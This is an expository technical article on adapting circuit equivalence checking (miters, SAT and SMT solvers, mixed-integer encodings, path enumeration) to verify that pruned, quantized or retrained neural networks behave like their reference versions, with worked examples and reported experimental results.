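# Applying circuit equivalence checking to neural networks

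## How circuit equivalence checking works, and why it is wanted for neural networks

Equivalence checking means proving that two designs give the same output on every allowed input, or finding an input on which they differ. Chip designers do this routinely because software rewrites a chip's logic many times between the first description and the finished silicon, and any rewrite can introduce a mistake. People who build neural networks have a similar need when they shrink a trained network, retrain it or compile it for new hardware, because they must know whether the new version still behaves like the old one.

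### Gates, circuits and repeated optimization

A digital circuit computes with bits, which are either 0 or 1. Its smallest parts are logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an inverter (a NOT gate) flips its input. An XOR gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Gates wired together without loops or storage form a combinational circuit, whose outputs depend only on the current inputs. Most chips also have memory, but when two designs have the same memory elements, a checker only needs to compare the combinational logic around them, as Feng and Abraham point out in *Formal Equivalence Checking* (2021).

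Checking tools often store a circuit as an and-inverter graph, in which every node is a two-input AND gate and a mark on a connection stands for an inverter. AND gates and inverters are enough because x OR y is the same as NOT (NOT x AND NOT y). *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) describes how a program builds the graph from the inputs towards the outputs. Before adding an AND node, the program checks a table for an existing node with the same two inputs and reuses it if there is one.

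The table catches literal copies, but the same function can still have more than one graph. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, shows two graphs of one four-input function. The first has 6 nodes, with 4 on the longest path from input to output, and the second has 7 nodes, with only 3 on the longest path. A designer short of chip area would pick the 6-node graph, but one who needs speed might well pick the 7-node graph because a signal passes through fewer gates.

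Logic synthesis software makes many choices of this sort as it turns a designer's description into gates and then reworks the gates for area, speed or power. In theory, each rework preserves the function by construction. *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification* (Jiang and Villa, 2009) explains that relying on this guarantee would require verifying the synthesis tools themselves, a process that would never end. It is more practical to check that the output of each phase is equivalent to its input.

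The comparison has to be trustworthy because designers usually move on to the next phase after a verdict of "equivalent". Feng and Abraham warn that a wrong verdict just before manufacture means remaking the chip. They add that wrong verdicts have occurred in real designs, and that possible causes include a bug in the checker and an incorrect specification from an engineer.

### The miter, built by hand

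A synthesis program might replace a circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with one that computes a AND (b OR c), which uses two gates instead of three. The two circuits are equal by the distributive law of logic, so a checker should be able to prove that they are equivalent.

A table of eight rows is enough to check whether two circuits with three inputs are equivalent. But a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, so its table would have about 18 quintillion rows. The standard alternative is the miter, a circuit that feeds the same input to two designs and outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ. Later papers cite *Verification of large synthesized designs* (Brand, 1993) for this construction.

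The miter for this pair feeds the inputs a, b and c to both circuits. An XOR gate takes the original's output, g, and the replacement's output, f, and produces m. Because m is 1 exactly when the two outputs differ, the circuits are equivalent if no input makes m equal to 1. Designs with several outputs need one XOR gate for each matching pair and an OR gate to combine the results.

A SAT solver can decide which of these holds. It is a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. Most SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables and negated variables with OR, and a solution must make every clause true. To translate the miter, we give each gate's output its own variable and write clauses that permit only the correct behavior of that gate. In the table, ¬ means NOT and ∨ means OR.

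| Where | Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | q = a AND b | (¬q ∨ a), (¬q ∨ b), (q ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) |
| Original | r = a AND c | (¬r ∨ a), (¬r ∨ c), (r ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬c) |
| Original | g = q OR r | (¬g ∨ q ∨ r), (g ∨ ¬q), (g ∨ ¬r) |
| Replacement | p = b OR c | (¬p ∨ b ∨ c), (p ∨ ¬b), (p ∨ ¬c) |
| Replacement | f = a AND p | (¬f ∨ a), (¬f ∨ p), (f ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬p) |
| Comparison | m = f XOR g | (¬m ∨ f ∨ g), (¬m ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g), (m ∨ ¬f ∨ g), (m ∨ f ∨ ¬g) |
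| Question | can m be 1? | (m) |

For q = a AND b, the two short clauses forbid q = 1 when either input is 0, and the long clause forbids q = 0 when both inputs are 1. The whole miter has 20 clauses over 9 variables. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that the size of this kind of translation grows only linearly with the size of the original formula. Multiplying the formula out by the distributive law, without the extra variables, can make it exponentially larger.

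In this example, the last clause forces m = 1, so f and g must differ. If f = 1 and g = 0, then f = 1 requires a = 1 and p = 1, while g = 0 requires q = 0 and r = 0. Since a = 1, q = 0 forces b = 0 and r = 0 forces c = 0. But p = 1 requires b or c to be 1, which is a contradiction. If instead f = 0 and g = 1, then q or r is 1, so a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. This makes p = 1 and therefore f = 1, which is also a contradiction. Both cases fail, so the solver returns UNSAT, for unsatisfiable.

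An UNSAT result proves that the two designs are equivalent. A SAT result comes with an input on which they differ. Suppose a faulty synthesis program produced (a AND b) XOR (a AND c) in place of the correct circuit. The solver would return SAT with the input a = b = c = 1, where the original outputs 1 and the faulty version outputs 0. The two agree on the other seven inputs, so a test on one random input would miss the fault seven times out of eight. The returned input also gives the engineer a place to start debugging.

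This is still the usual way to check circuits. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the miter and the SAT solver as the de facto pipeline, and *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) uses circuit miters as one of its benchmarks for SAT solving.

Writing the clauses is easy, but the search can be very hard, and Mishchenko and colleagues reject the belief that combinational equivalence checking is solved. Arithmetic is particularly difficult. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, report that modern SAT solvers cannot prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers agree on their middle output bit. A specialized form of simulation proves it in 4 minutes, but its memory use doubles with every added input. Practical checkers make the search easier by first proving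 that points inside the two designs match and merging them, a technique called sweeping. It works best when the designs have similar internal structure, and Zhu and colleagues observe that aggressive synthesis tends to destroy this similarity.

The multiplier result suggests that circuit equivalence checking will be hard to apply directly to neural networks, because they consist largely of multiplications and additions.

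### What a network computes

A feed-forward neural network is also a graph of simple operations without loops, but its values are real numbers. Its units, called neurons, form layers, and each layer feeds the next. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called a bias. It then usually applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which computes max(0, x) and so replaces negative numbers with 0. Equivalence checking starts after training has fixed the weights and biases.

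Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give a small example with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and two outputs:

- z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the weighted sums are z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 2. ReLU turns them into h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and the outputs are y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −2. In a classifier, each output would be the score of one class, and the class with the highest score would be the prediction.

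Removing the ReLU from the neuron h₂ in the same example, so that h₂ equals z₂, gives a network counterpart to the pair of circuits. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z₂ is at least 1, so the ReLU has no effect and the two networks agree exactly. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, however, the original network outputs 6 and 0, while the altered one outputs 8 and 4. Whether the change is safe therefore depends on the input region, the set of inputs over which the claim must hold. The ReLU on h₁ can't be removed in the same way, because the neuron's weighted sum ranges from −1 to 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its ReLU is on for some of these inputs and off for others, which makes h₁ an unstable neuron.

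A SAT solver handles only variables that are true or false, so equations over real numbers need other solvers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends a SAT solver with theories such as linear arithmetic over real numbers, so that one formula can combine clauses with equations like those above. A mixed-integer linear solver works on linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable limited to 0 and 1 can record whether a ReLU is on or off. Albarghouthi attributes most of the difficulty to this on-or-off choice. Without it, a solver could solve the problem in polynomial time. Each unstable neuron adds another choice, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

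A checking method is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Using a miter with a SAT solver is both sound and complete, but it can take impractically long, and commercial circuit checkers sometimes stop without an answer on complex blocks.

A checker for neural networks can easily be sound but incomplete. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has no exact description in linear arithmetic, so Albarghouthi bounds its output over ranges of inputs. For any input above 1, for instance, the encoding requires only that the output lie between 0.73 and 1. If a checker uses this encoding to compare a network with an identical copy, the solver can assign 0.75 to a neuron in the original and 0.95 to the same neuron in the copy, on the same input, and report a difference that does not exist. A proof of equivalence under this encoding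 would still be valid, because the sigmoid's true values always lie within the bounds.

### Why people compare networks

Most of the demand for equivalence checking comes from making networks smaller. Large networks need more memory and computation than phones, sensors and other edge devices can offer, and *SimCert* (2026) names two common remedies: quantization, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes parts that contribute little to the result. Eleftheriadis and colleagues add distillation, which transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller one. They also include updates to a network already in use, for example to make it withstand adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error). Such an update often involves retraining. A compiler may also reorder or combine a network's operations to suit a particular chip.

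Recompilation is the change most similar to logic synthesis, because it is meant to preserve the network's function. The other changes deliberately alter the function and aim only to keep it close enough to the original. Albarghouthi considers it highly unlikely that two networks would choose the same class on every possible input, and adds that most possible images are meaningless noise. For these reasons, the field uses several relaxed definitions of equivalence.

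How closely the new network resembles the old one internally also varies. *MUC-G4* (2025) reused parts of a proof about an original network to verify compressed versions of it. These parts carried over well to quantized networks. Pruning disturbed the similarity between neurons more, and the search required more computation. This matters for applying circuit checking methods to neural networks, because circuit checkers benefit greatly from internal similarity.

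Whatever it is used for, equivalence checking has the advantage that nobody has to write down what the network should do. Jiang and Villa distinguish it from property checking, which tests whether a chip design is what its designer wanted. Equivalence checking tests whether one stage of the design matches the stage before. For a network that recognizes cats, the question of what the designer wanted has no precise form, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat correctly. Albarghouthi observes that this is why people turn to deep learning for such tasks. The question of whether the network matches its previous version can still be exact, because the old network, called the reference network, serves as the specification, just as the earlier design does for a chip. However, a proof of equivalence shows only that the new network matches the reference network, including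 its mistakes.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with a list of directions for further work. The last was to explore how well solutions from other fields, such as the equivalence checking of digital circuits, would work for neural networks. But they thought that checking two networks layer by layer might need new ideas.

To what extent can the methods that prove two circuits equivalent also prove two neural networks equivalent? When a method does not work for networks, which difference between circuits and networks prevents it from working?

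## What counts as equivalent

The obvious definition of equivalence for two circuits is that they produce the same output bits for every input. Neural networks can be compared by weaker standards, and two networks can meet one of these standards but fail another.

### Equal outputs, close outputs and equal classes

In the definitions that follow, f is the reference network, f′ is the changed network and X is the input region.

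Strict equivalence carries the circuit definition over unchanged:

- f(x) = f′(x) for every x in X

Requiring two models to compute the same function makes sense when nobody meant to change the function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), for example, examines whether two implementations compute the same function.

ε-equivalence accepts any difference smaller than a tolerance ε:

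- ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of differences into one number. Eleftheriadis and colleagues allow three norms. L₁ adds up the absolute differences, L₂ is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest absolute difference. Suppose one network outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for some input and the other outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The distance is 0.2 under L₁, about 0.12 under L₂ and 0.1 under L∞. With ε = 0.15, this input violates ε-equivalence under L₁ but not under the other two, so anyone claiming ε-equivalence should state which norm they used. The examples below use L∞.

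For a classifier, the order of the scores usually matters more than their values. Top-k equivalence requires the same k highest-scoring classes, in the same order, for every x in X. The two outputs above both rank class 2 first, class 1 second and class 3 third, so they agree for every k. Top-1 equivalence is the case k = 1:

- argmax f(x) = argmax f′(x) for every x in X

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) recommends ε-equivalence for regression, where the output is a quantity such as a speed, and Top-1 equivalence for classification. Two networks are Top-1 equivalent if their outputs always have the same argmax, the position of the highest score.

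Two networks can have close scores without predicting the same class, and the reverse is also possible. If the reference network outputs (0.51, 0.49) and the changed network outputs (0.49, 0.51), each score differs by only 0.02, but the predicted classes differ. Outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4) give the same class, although the scores differ by 0.39. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) checked both properties on networks that classify handwritten digits, and the two verdicts differed on some queries.

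If two networks are ε-equivalent, they choose the same top class on any input where the reference network's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε. Switching networks can lower the top score by less than ε and raise any other score by less than ε, so no other class can overtake it. The networks can therefore choose different classes only on inputs near a boundary between two classes, but a large input region nearly always contains some.

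### Small differences add up

Chip designers check the version of a circuit produced by each phase of synthesis against the previous version. If every check succeeds, the last version equals the first, because strict equality is transitive (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C).

ε-equivalence lacks this property. Take three very simple networks that ignore their input and always output 0, 0.008 and 0.016. With ε = 0.01, the network that outputs 0.008 is ε-equivalent to both of the others. But 0 and 0.016 differ by 0.016, which is more than the tolerance. After ten changes that each stay within ε, the only guarantee is a total difference below 10ε. An engineer who needs a fixed tolerance can divide it among the planned steps, or compare every new version directly with the original.

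Top-k equivalence is transitive. If networks A and B always rank the top k classes the same way, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

The distinction also matters for sweeping. If the merged points are only nearly equal, each merge can add a little error, and the checker would have to track the total.

### Which inputs have to agree

By default, two circuits are equivalent only if they give the same output for every pattern of input bits. Sometimes, though, a designer knows that certain patterns never occur. For instance, a decimal digit stored in four bits uses only 10 of the 16 possible patterns. The designer can declare the other six "don't cares", which lets the synthesis program choose any output for them. The checker then needs a few extra clauses that forbid those patterns, or it might report a difference on an input that never occurs.

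The same technique works for a network whose inputs are codes. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used census records in which a three-bit code stood for one of five categories of race. Three of the eight codes had no meaning, so the researchers added a condition to exclude them.

No such list exists for images. It's easy to require every pixel to lie between 0 and 255, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues add bounds of this kind to their formulas. But nobody has a formula that separates pictures of digits from the noise that makes up most of the images within those bounds. People who check networks therefore have to choose a region they can describe.

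The usual choice of input region is a small ball around a known data point. Under the L∞ norm, this ball is a box in which every pixel may move up or down by the same small amount. In one set of tests that Teuber, Kern and colleagues reused, the boxes surrounded 100 reference images and allowed each of the 784 pixels to change by at most 3, 4, 5 or 6 units. Another set of tests let between 15 and 24 chosen pixels take any value and fixed the rest. A tool can also search for the largest radius at which the property still holds. According to the 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues, an earlier tool called MILPEquiv can do this.

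The objection to small balls is that a proof for 100 of them covers almost none of the inputs a network will receive in use. A new handwritten digit will not be a slightly altered copy of one of the 100 stored images. Even a stored digit moved two pixels to the left usually falls outside its ball, because many pixels along the digit's edges change completely.

Simply enlarging the region does not help much. Teuber and colleagues (2024) argue that Top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove on large regions because pruning always changes some decisions there, which makes the equivalence false.

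### Using the reference network's confidence

Their answer is δ-Top-1 equivalence, which ignores inputs on which the reference network is unsure. Classifiers commonly turn their raw scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function:

- softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The results are positive and add up to 1. For a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, the definition is:

- argmax f(x) = argmax f′(x) for every x in X where the reference network's highest confidence is at least δ

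With δ = 0.9, the equivalence check still covers an input for which the reference network outputs (0.95, 0.05), but no longer covers one for which it outputs (0.51, 0.49). The threshold acts as a don't-care condition, except that the reference network's outputs, rather than a designer, determine which inputs to ignore.

Softmax contains exponentials, which linear solvers can't handle exactly. Teuber and colleagues replace the confidence condition with a simpler one: the top raw score must lead every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. The two conditions are the same with two classes, but with five, the lead condition also admits some inputs whose confidence is only about 0.69. The check is therefore still sound, but it can raise false alarms on these extra inputs.

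The researchers tested this on small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where classifiers must be small enough to keep up with the data. They pruned four networks by 10 to 50 percent and retrained them briefly, which gave 40 pairs to compare. They used boxes over the normalized inputs, with sizes from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, instead of balls around data points. Combining the pairs and boxes with eight confidence thresholds produced 1,600 queries. Their tool, VeryDiff, found real disagreements in 1,427 of them and proved equivalence in 77.

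That is a low success rate, but many of the changed networks had become much worse. One fell from about 75% accuracy to 46% after losing 30% of its neurons, and a checker should reject such a network. VeryDiff did better on milder changes. It proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds for one network that lost 10% of its neurons and then trained for one more pass over the data. It also proved 347 of 1,152 queries on pruned and retrained networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, which mostly kept their accuracy.

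The value of such a proof depends on the reference network's calibration. A well-calibrated network is right on about 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence, for example. An underconfident reference network may reach the threshold on very few inputs, so the proof covers very little. If it never reaches the threshold, any network passes. An overconfident one reaches the threshold on inputs where its predictions are unreliable, and a harmless disagreement on one of these can make the check fail.

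Teuber and colleagues reply that people already trust the reference network, including its confidence, and that other researchers are working on better calibration. This is reasonable for inputs that resemble the data used to measure calibration. But a large box also contains combinations of features that never occur together, and good calibration on real data doesn't guarantee sensible confidence on those combinations.

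The definition is also asymmetric, because it does not depend on the changed network's confidence. As a result, it is not transitive. Suppose three successive versions output (0.95, 0.05), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for some input, and δ = 0.9. The second version agrees with the first. The comparison of the third with the second skips this input, because the second version's confidence is below δ. Both checks can succeed even though the third version contradicts a confident decision of the first. As with ε-equivalence, it is safer to compare each version with the original.

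### Circuits that are allowed to be wrong

Circuit engineers also relax equality. Image processing and neural networks can often tolerate slightly wrong arithmetic, so designers can use a simpler circuit, called an approximate circuit, that takes less power and less space on the chip.

An approximate adder for two 4-bit numbers could add the upper two bits of each number correctly but combine the lower two bits with OR gates, without carrying into the upper bits. It computes 4 + 3 = 7 correctly. For 7 + 7, the upper parts give 4 + 4 = 8 and the lower parts give 3 OR 3 = 3, so the output is 11 instead of 14. Three common measures describe the error over all 256 possible inputs.

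| Measure | Meaning | Value for this adder |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | largest gap between the exact and approximate sums | 3 |
| Mean error | average gap over all inputs | 0.75 |
| Error rate | share of inputs with a wrong sum | 112 of 256, about 44% |

An ordinary miter is of little use here because it would return SAT with some input such as 1 + 1, and the designer already knows that the circuits differ. *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (Češka, Matyáš et al., 2020) uses an approximation miter instead. A subtractor replaces the XOR gates and computes the numerical difference between the two outputs. A comparator then outputs 1 if the size of the difference exceeds a threshold T. For the adder above, T = 3 gives UNSAT, which proves that the error never exceeds 3. T = 2 gives SAT, with an input such as 7 + 7. An engineer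 can find the exact worst-case error by trying different thresholds.

*Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* (2025) calls the same construction an "error miter". The miter checks essentially the same property as ε-equivalence, but with whole numbers instead of real numbers. Relaxed equality therefore does not by itself prevent circuit methods from being used on networks.

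Checking an error bound instead of exact equivalence makes the solver's work less predictable. Češka and colleagues found approximate 16-bit multipliers whose error bound took less than a second to check, and very similar ones that took several minutes. Their program searches for small circuits by making random changes, so they limited how long the SAT solver could backtrack and discarded any candidate it couldn't finish checking within that limit. This strategy produced approximate 32-bit multipliers with guaranteed error bounds. It works because the designer is free to pick a different circuit. Someone who prunes a network has similar freedom, and could in principle choose a version that is easy to verify.

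### Counting the inputs on which two designs differ

A SAT solver returns yes or no, which is enough for a worst-case bound, but mean error and error rate require a sum or a count over all inputs. Simulation can estimate them, but Češka and colleagues note that trying every input becomes impractical beyond 12-bit operands. They cite one study that tested 16-bit adders on 100 million inputs. That is only about 2% of the possible inputs, so the test could have missed the worst error.

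Binary decision diagrams offer an exact alternative. They store a Boolean function as a graph in which a program can count all the inputs that give 1. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) reports exact mean errors for approximate adders computed this way. For multipliers, however, the graphs grow exponentially with the number of inputs. According to *Optimization of BDD-based Approximation Error Metrics Calculations* (2022), SAT solving can determine the worst-case error of multipliers up to 32 bits, but is not suitable for the other error measures.

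Baluta and colleagues brought counting to binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Their tool, NPAQ, translates such networks into Boolean clauses. For two networks f₁ and f₂, the formula is:

- f₁(x) = y₁ and f₂(x) = y₂ and y₁ ≠ y₂

An ordinary solver looks for one solution to a formula, while NPAQ estimates how many solutions there are. In a small example with three input bits, one network outputs 1 for the inputs 011, 101 and 111. Another network, with different weights, outputs 1 only for 101 and 111. The formula for inputs on which the two networks differ has one solution, x = 011, so they differ on one input in eight.

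Counting needs more care than solving because the translation into clauses introduces extra variables. If an extra variable can be 0 or 1 without affecting the result, a simple count includes the same input twice. NPAQ avoids this by counting only distinct assignments to the input bits.

Exact counting is too slow for large formulas, so NPAQ estimates the count. It divides the solutions into small groups of roughly equal size with random hash functions, uses a SAT solver to count the solutions in one group, and multiplies by the number of groups. At the default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate will usually be between about 556 and 1,800.

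Random testing is simpler and often good enough. If 3,000 random inputs reveal no disagreement, an engineer can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs. But if they disagree on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the disagreement. Hash-based counting stays accurate when disagreements are rare, which matters if an attacker might look for them.

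Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 1,056 formulas from 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. The formulas counted misclassified variants of an image, inputs that set off a planted trigger, and people whose predicted income changed with an attribute such as gender. None compared a network with its compressed version. The income questions are the closest to equivalence checking because they compare two outputs, though both come from the same network. For a network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons, three of these counts took 16 to 20 minutes each at the default precision factor of 1.8. Narrowing the factor to 1.1 raised this to between 3 and 9 hours.

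An ordinary network takes real-valued inputs, so there may be infinitely many disagreements to count. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which counts the inputs that violate a property of a single network, rounds each input to three decimal places. Coarser rounding made the count faster but less accurate.

*SimCert* defines ε-γ similarity, which requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the input region's volume. The motivation is that ε-equivalence rejects a network that exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and one that exceeds it on 10%, without distinguishing between them.

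*SimCert* computes a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs on which the two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance. This minimum can be far below the true share. In the paper's one-dimensional example, an older method guarantees 13.9% and the new one guarantees 23.6%, but a direct calculation from the example's bounds on the output difference shows that it stays within the tolerance for about 78% of inputs. This calculation is easy with one input dimension but much harder with hundreds.

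Counts and volumes also depend on how much weight each input receives. NPAQ gives every permitted input the same weight, and Baluta and colleagues leave other weightings to future work. Most possible images are noise, so two networks might agree on 99.5% of all possible 784-pixel images and still disagree on every picture of a real digit.

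## Joining two networks into one satisfiability problem

The miter also works for neural networks, with few changes. Both networks share the same input variables, each neuron adds a few constraints, and a final constraint requires the outputs to violate the chosen definition of equivalence. SAT and UNSAT mean the same as for circuits. Eleftheriadis and colleagues wrote such formulas for an SMT solver.

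### Writing the formula

Their two-neuron network can serve as the reference network. The changed network is a copy without the ReLU on the first hidden neuron, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Primes mark values in the changed network, and ∧ means AND.

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Input region | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Weighted sums | z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 |
| First ReLU | (z₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁) ∨ (z₁ < 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) |
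| Second ReLU | (z₂ ≥ 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂) ∨ (z₂ < 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) |
| Outputs | y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2 |
| Changed network | the same constraints with primed variables, but h₁′ = z₁′ replaces the first ReLU |

The final constraint depends on the definition of equivalence:

- Strict: y₁ ≠ y₁′ or y₂ ≠ y₂′
- ε-equivalence under L∞: |y₁ − y₁′| ≥ ε or |y₂ − y₂′| ≥ ε
- Top-1: (y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂′ > y₁′) or (y₂ > y₁ and y₁′ ≥ y₂′)

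The Top-1 constraint uses both ≥ and >, so ties go to class 1 and each network always has exactly one top class. With ten classes, the constraint has 90 alternatives, one for each ordered pair of different classes.

The two networks differ only where z₁ is negative, which is a quarter of the input square, so the strict query returns SAT. Their first outputs differ by −2z₁ there, and z₁ is never below −1, so the largest difference is 2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The ε query therefore returns SAT for ε = 1 and UNSAT for ε = 2.5. The Top-1 query also returns SAT. At that same point, the reference network outputs 0 and −2 and predicts class 1, while the changed network outputs −2 and −1 and predicts class 2. The predicted classes differ in only 2% of the square, in the corner where x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.8.

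An SMT solver can prove the case ε = 2.5 by trying both sides of each "or" and checking whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. The case z₂ < 0 is impossible, because z₂ is at least 1. If z₁ ≥ 0, the outputs are equal. If z₁ < 0, a difference of 2.5 would need z₁ ≤ −1.25, which is out of range.

### What an SMT solver could prove

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran these queries on a laptop with the SMT solver Z3. Most of their networks classified handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. For these networks they set ε to 5 under L₁ and 10 under L∞.

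| Networks compared | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, 5,592,010 parameters each | strict, ε, Top-1 | UNSAT in 24 to 26 minutes |
| Identical, 7,960 parameters each | strict, ε, Top-1 | UNSAT in under 3 seconds |
| 7,960 parameters, one changed | ε | UNSAT in 30 seconds |
| 7,960 parameters, one changed | Top-1 | no answer in 10 minutes |
| 7,960 parameters, two changed | ε, Top-1 | no answer in 10 minutes |
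| One hidden layer against two | strict | SAT in 2 to 45 seconds |
| One hidden layer against two | ε, Top-1 | SAT in 16 to 120 seconds, except one query that ran out of memory |

Size clearly isn't the main obstacle, because Z3 handled a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons but failed on one with a single hidden layer of ten. When the two networks were identical, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which suggests that Z3 hardly searched. Both copies compute the same expressions from the same inputs, so Z3 could probably merge them while simplifying the formula, much as an and-inverter graph reuses an existing AND node.

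If a weight changes, this shortcut no longer works for the neuron that uses that weight or for anything computed from that neuron. Two copies of ten ReLUs allow up to 2²⁰ (about a million) on-off combinations, and the Top-1 query combines these with 90 pairs of classes.

Yet a short calculation would probably settle the ε queries. The changes were apparently no larger than 0.1, and 7,840 of the 7,960 parameters are weights on pixels, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Changing one of these weights by 0.1 shifts the neuron's weighted sum by at most 0.1, and the ReLU can't enlarge the shift. An output could then move by 10 only if the weight connecting the neuron to it were at least 100 in magnitude. Z3 did not derive this bound for two changed weights because the formula describes two separate networks and has no variable for the difference between them.

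The Top-1 query is harder for another reason. Even a tiny change to a weight slightly moves the boundaries between classes, so the correct answer was probably SAT, but the inputs on which the networks differ would lie in very thin strips along them. Eleftheriadis and colleagues observed that Z3 finds differing inputs much faster than it proves equivalence, since one example is enough for SAT. That speed seems to depend on differing inputs being common, as they are for two separately trained networks.

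Their other experiments fit this pattern. They compared three versions of a lane-keeping car controller, trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes over the data. Z3 found a strict difference in about 2 seconds for each pair, but it could not decide within 10 minutes whether the steering outputs ever differed by more than 0.5. Two small networks with different structures did pass a Top-1 check, which took 182 seconds. These networks were built to detect three consecutive 1s in a ten-bit string, and a program could have checked them much faster by running both on all 1,024 strings.

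### Giving each ReLU a switch

Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, used a mixed-integer linear solver instead. They replaced the "or" in each ReLU with a variable s that must be 0 or 1. In the example, z₁ lies between −1 and 2, and the constraints are:

- h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁
- h₁ ≤ 2s
- h₁ ≤ z₁ + (1 − s)

If s = 1, the last line forces h₁ = z₁, and if s = 0, the second line forces h₁ = 0. The numbers in these constraints come from the bounds on z₁, so the encoding needs such bounds for every neuron. Only unstable neurons need a switch. The second neuron has none because z₂ is always positive, so h₂ = z₂.

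The solver first lets s be a fraction, which leaves an easy linear problem but loosens the ReLU. At z₁ = 0, for instance, s = 1/3 lets h₁ be as high as 2/3, although the true value is 0. If the loose version contains no violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver creates one branch with s = 0 and one with s = 1, and repeats the process in each. Tighter bounds on the weighted sums reduce the looseness and show that some neurons are stable, so Kleine Büning and colleagues spent up to 20 seconds on each bound before the main search.

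A mixed-integer solver can also maximize a quantity. In the two-neuron example, a single run could find that the largest output difference is 2, whereas the SMT formula tests one value of ε at a time. MILPEquiv, the tool of Kleine Büning and colleagues, uses this kind of optimization to find the largest ball around a group of training images in which two networks agree. It searches for the smallest ball that contains a disagreement, because if it maximized the radius directly, the solver could pick the center as its input and let the radius grow without limit.

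Their reference network had 64 input pixels and hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. They compared it with pruned versions and with smaller networks trained on its outputs. Finding a Top-1 radius took between 1 and 30 minutes. They also tried a weaker requirement, that the reference network's class be among the changed network's top two. This requirement is more complicated to encode, and after three hours the solver had found only upper and lower bounds on the radius.

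The running time depended mostly on the number of switches. Small balls were easier because they gave tighter bounds. Without a ball, the solver found a disagreement within a minute, but the image it returned was noise. An image inside one of the balls was more useful. The researchers and the reference network both classified it as a 0, but a version of the network with 20% of its weights removed classified it as a 6.

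### Following regions through both networks

A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches between on and off. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues used this fact to compare two networks region by region, a method called path enumeration. Their tool, NNEquiv, sends the whole input region through the reference network and cuts it wherever a neuron's weighted sum crosses 0. It then sends each piece through the changed network, cutting it again where necessary. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so a linear solver can find the largest difference between their outputs.

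In the two-neuron example, the line z₁ = 0 cuts the square into two pieces, and the changed network makes no further cuts. The largest difference is 0 on one piece and 2 on the other.

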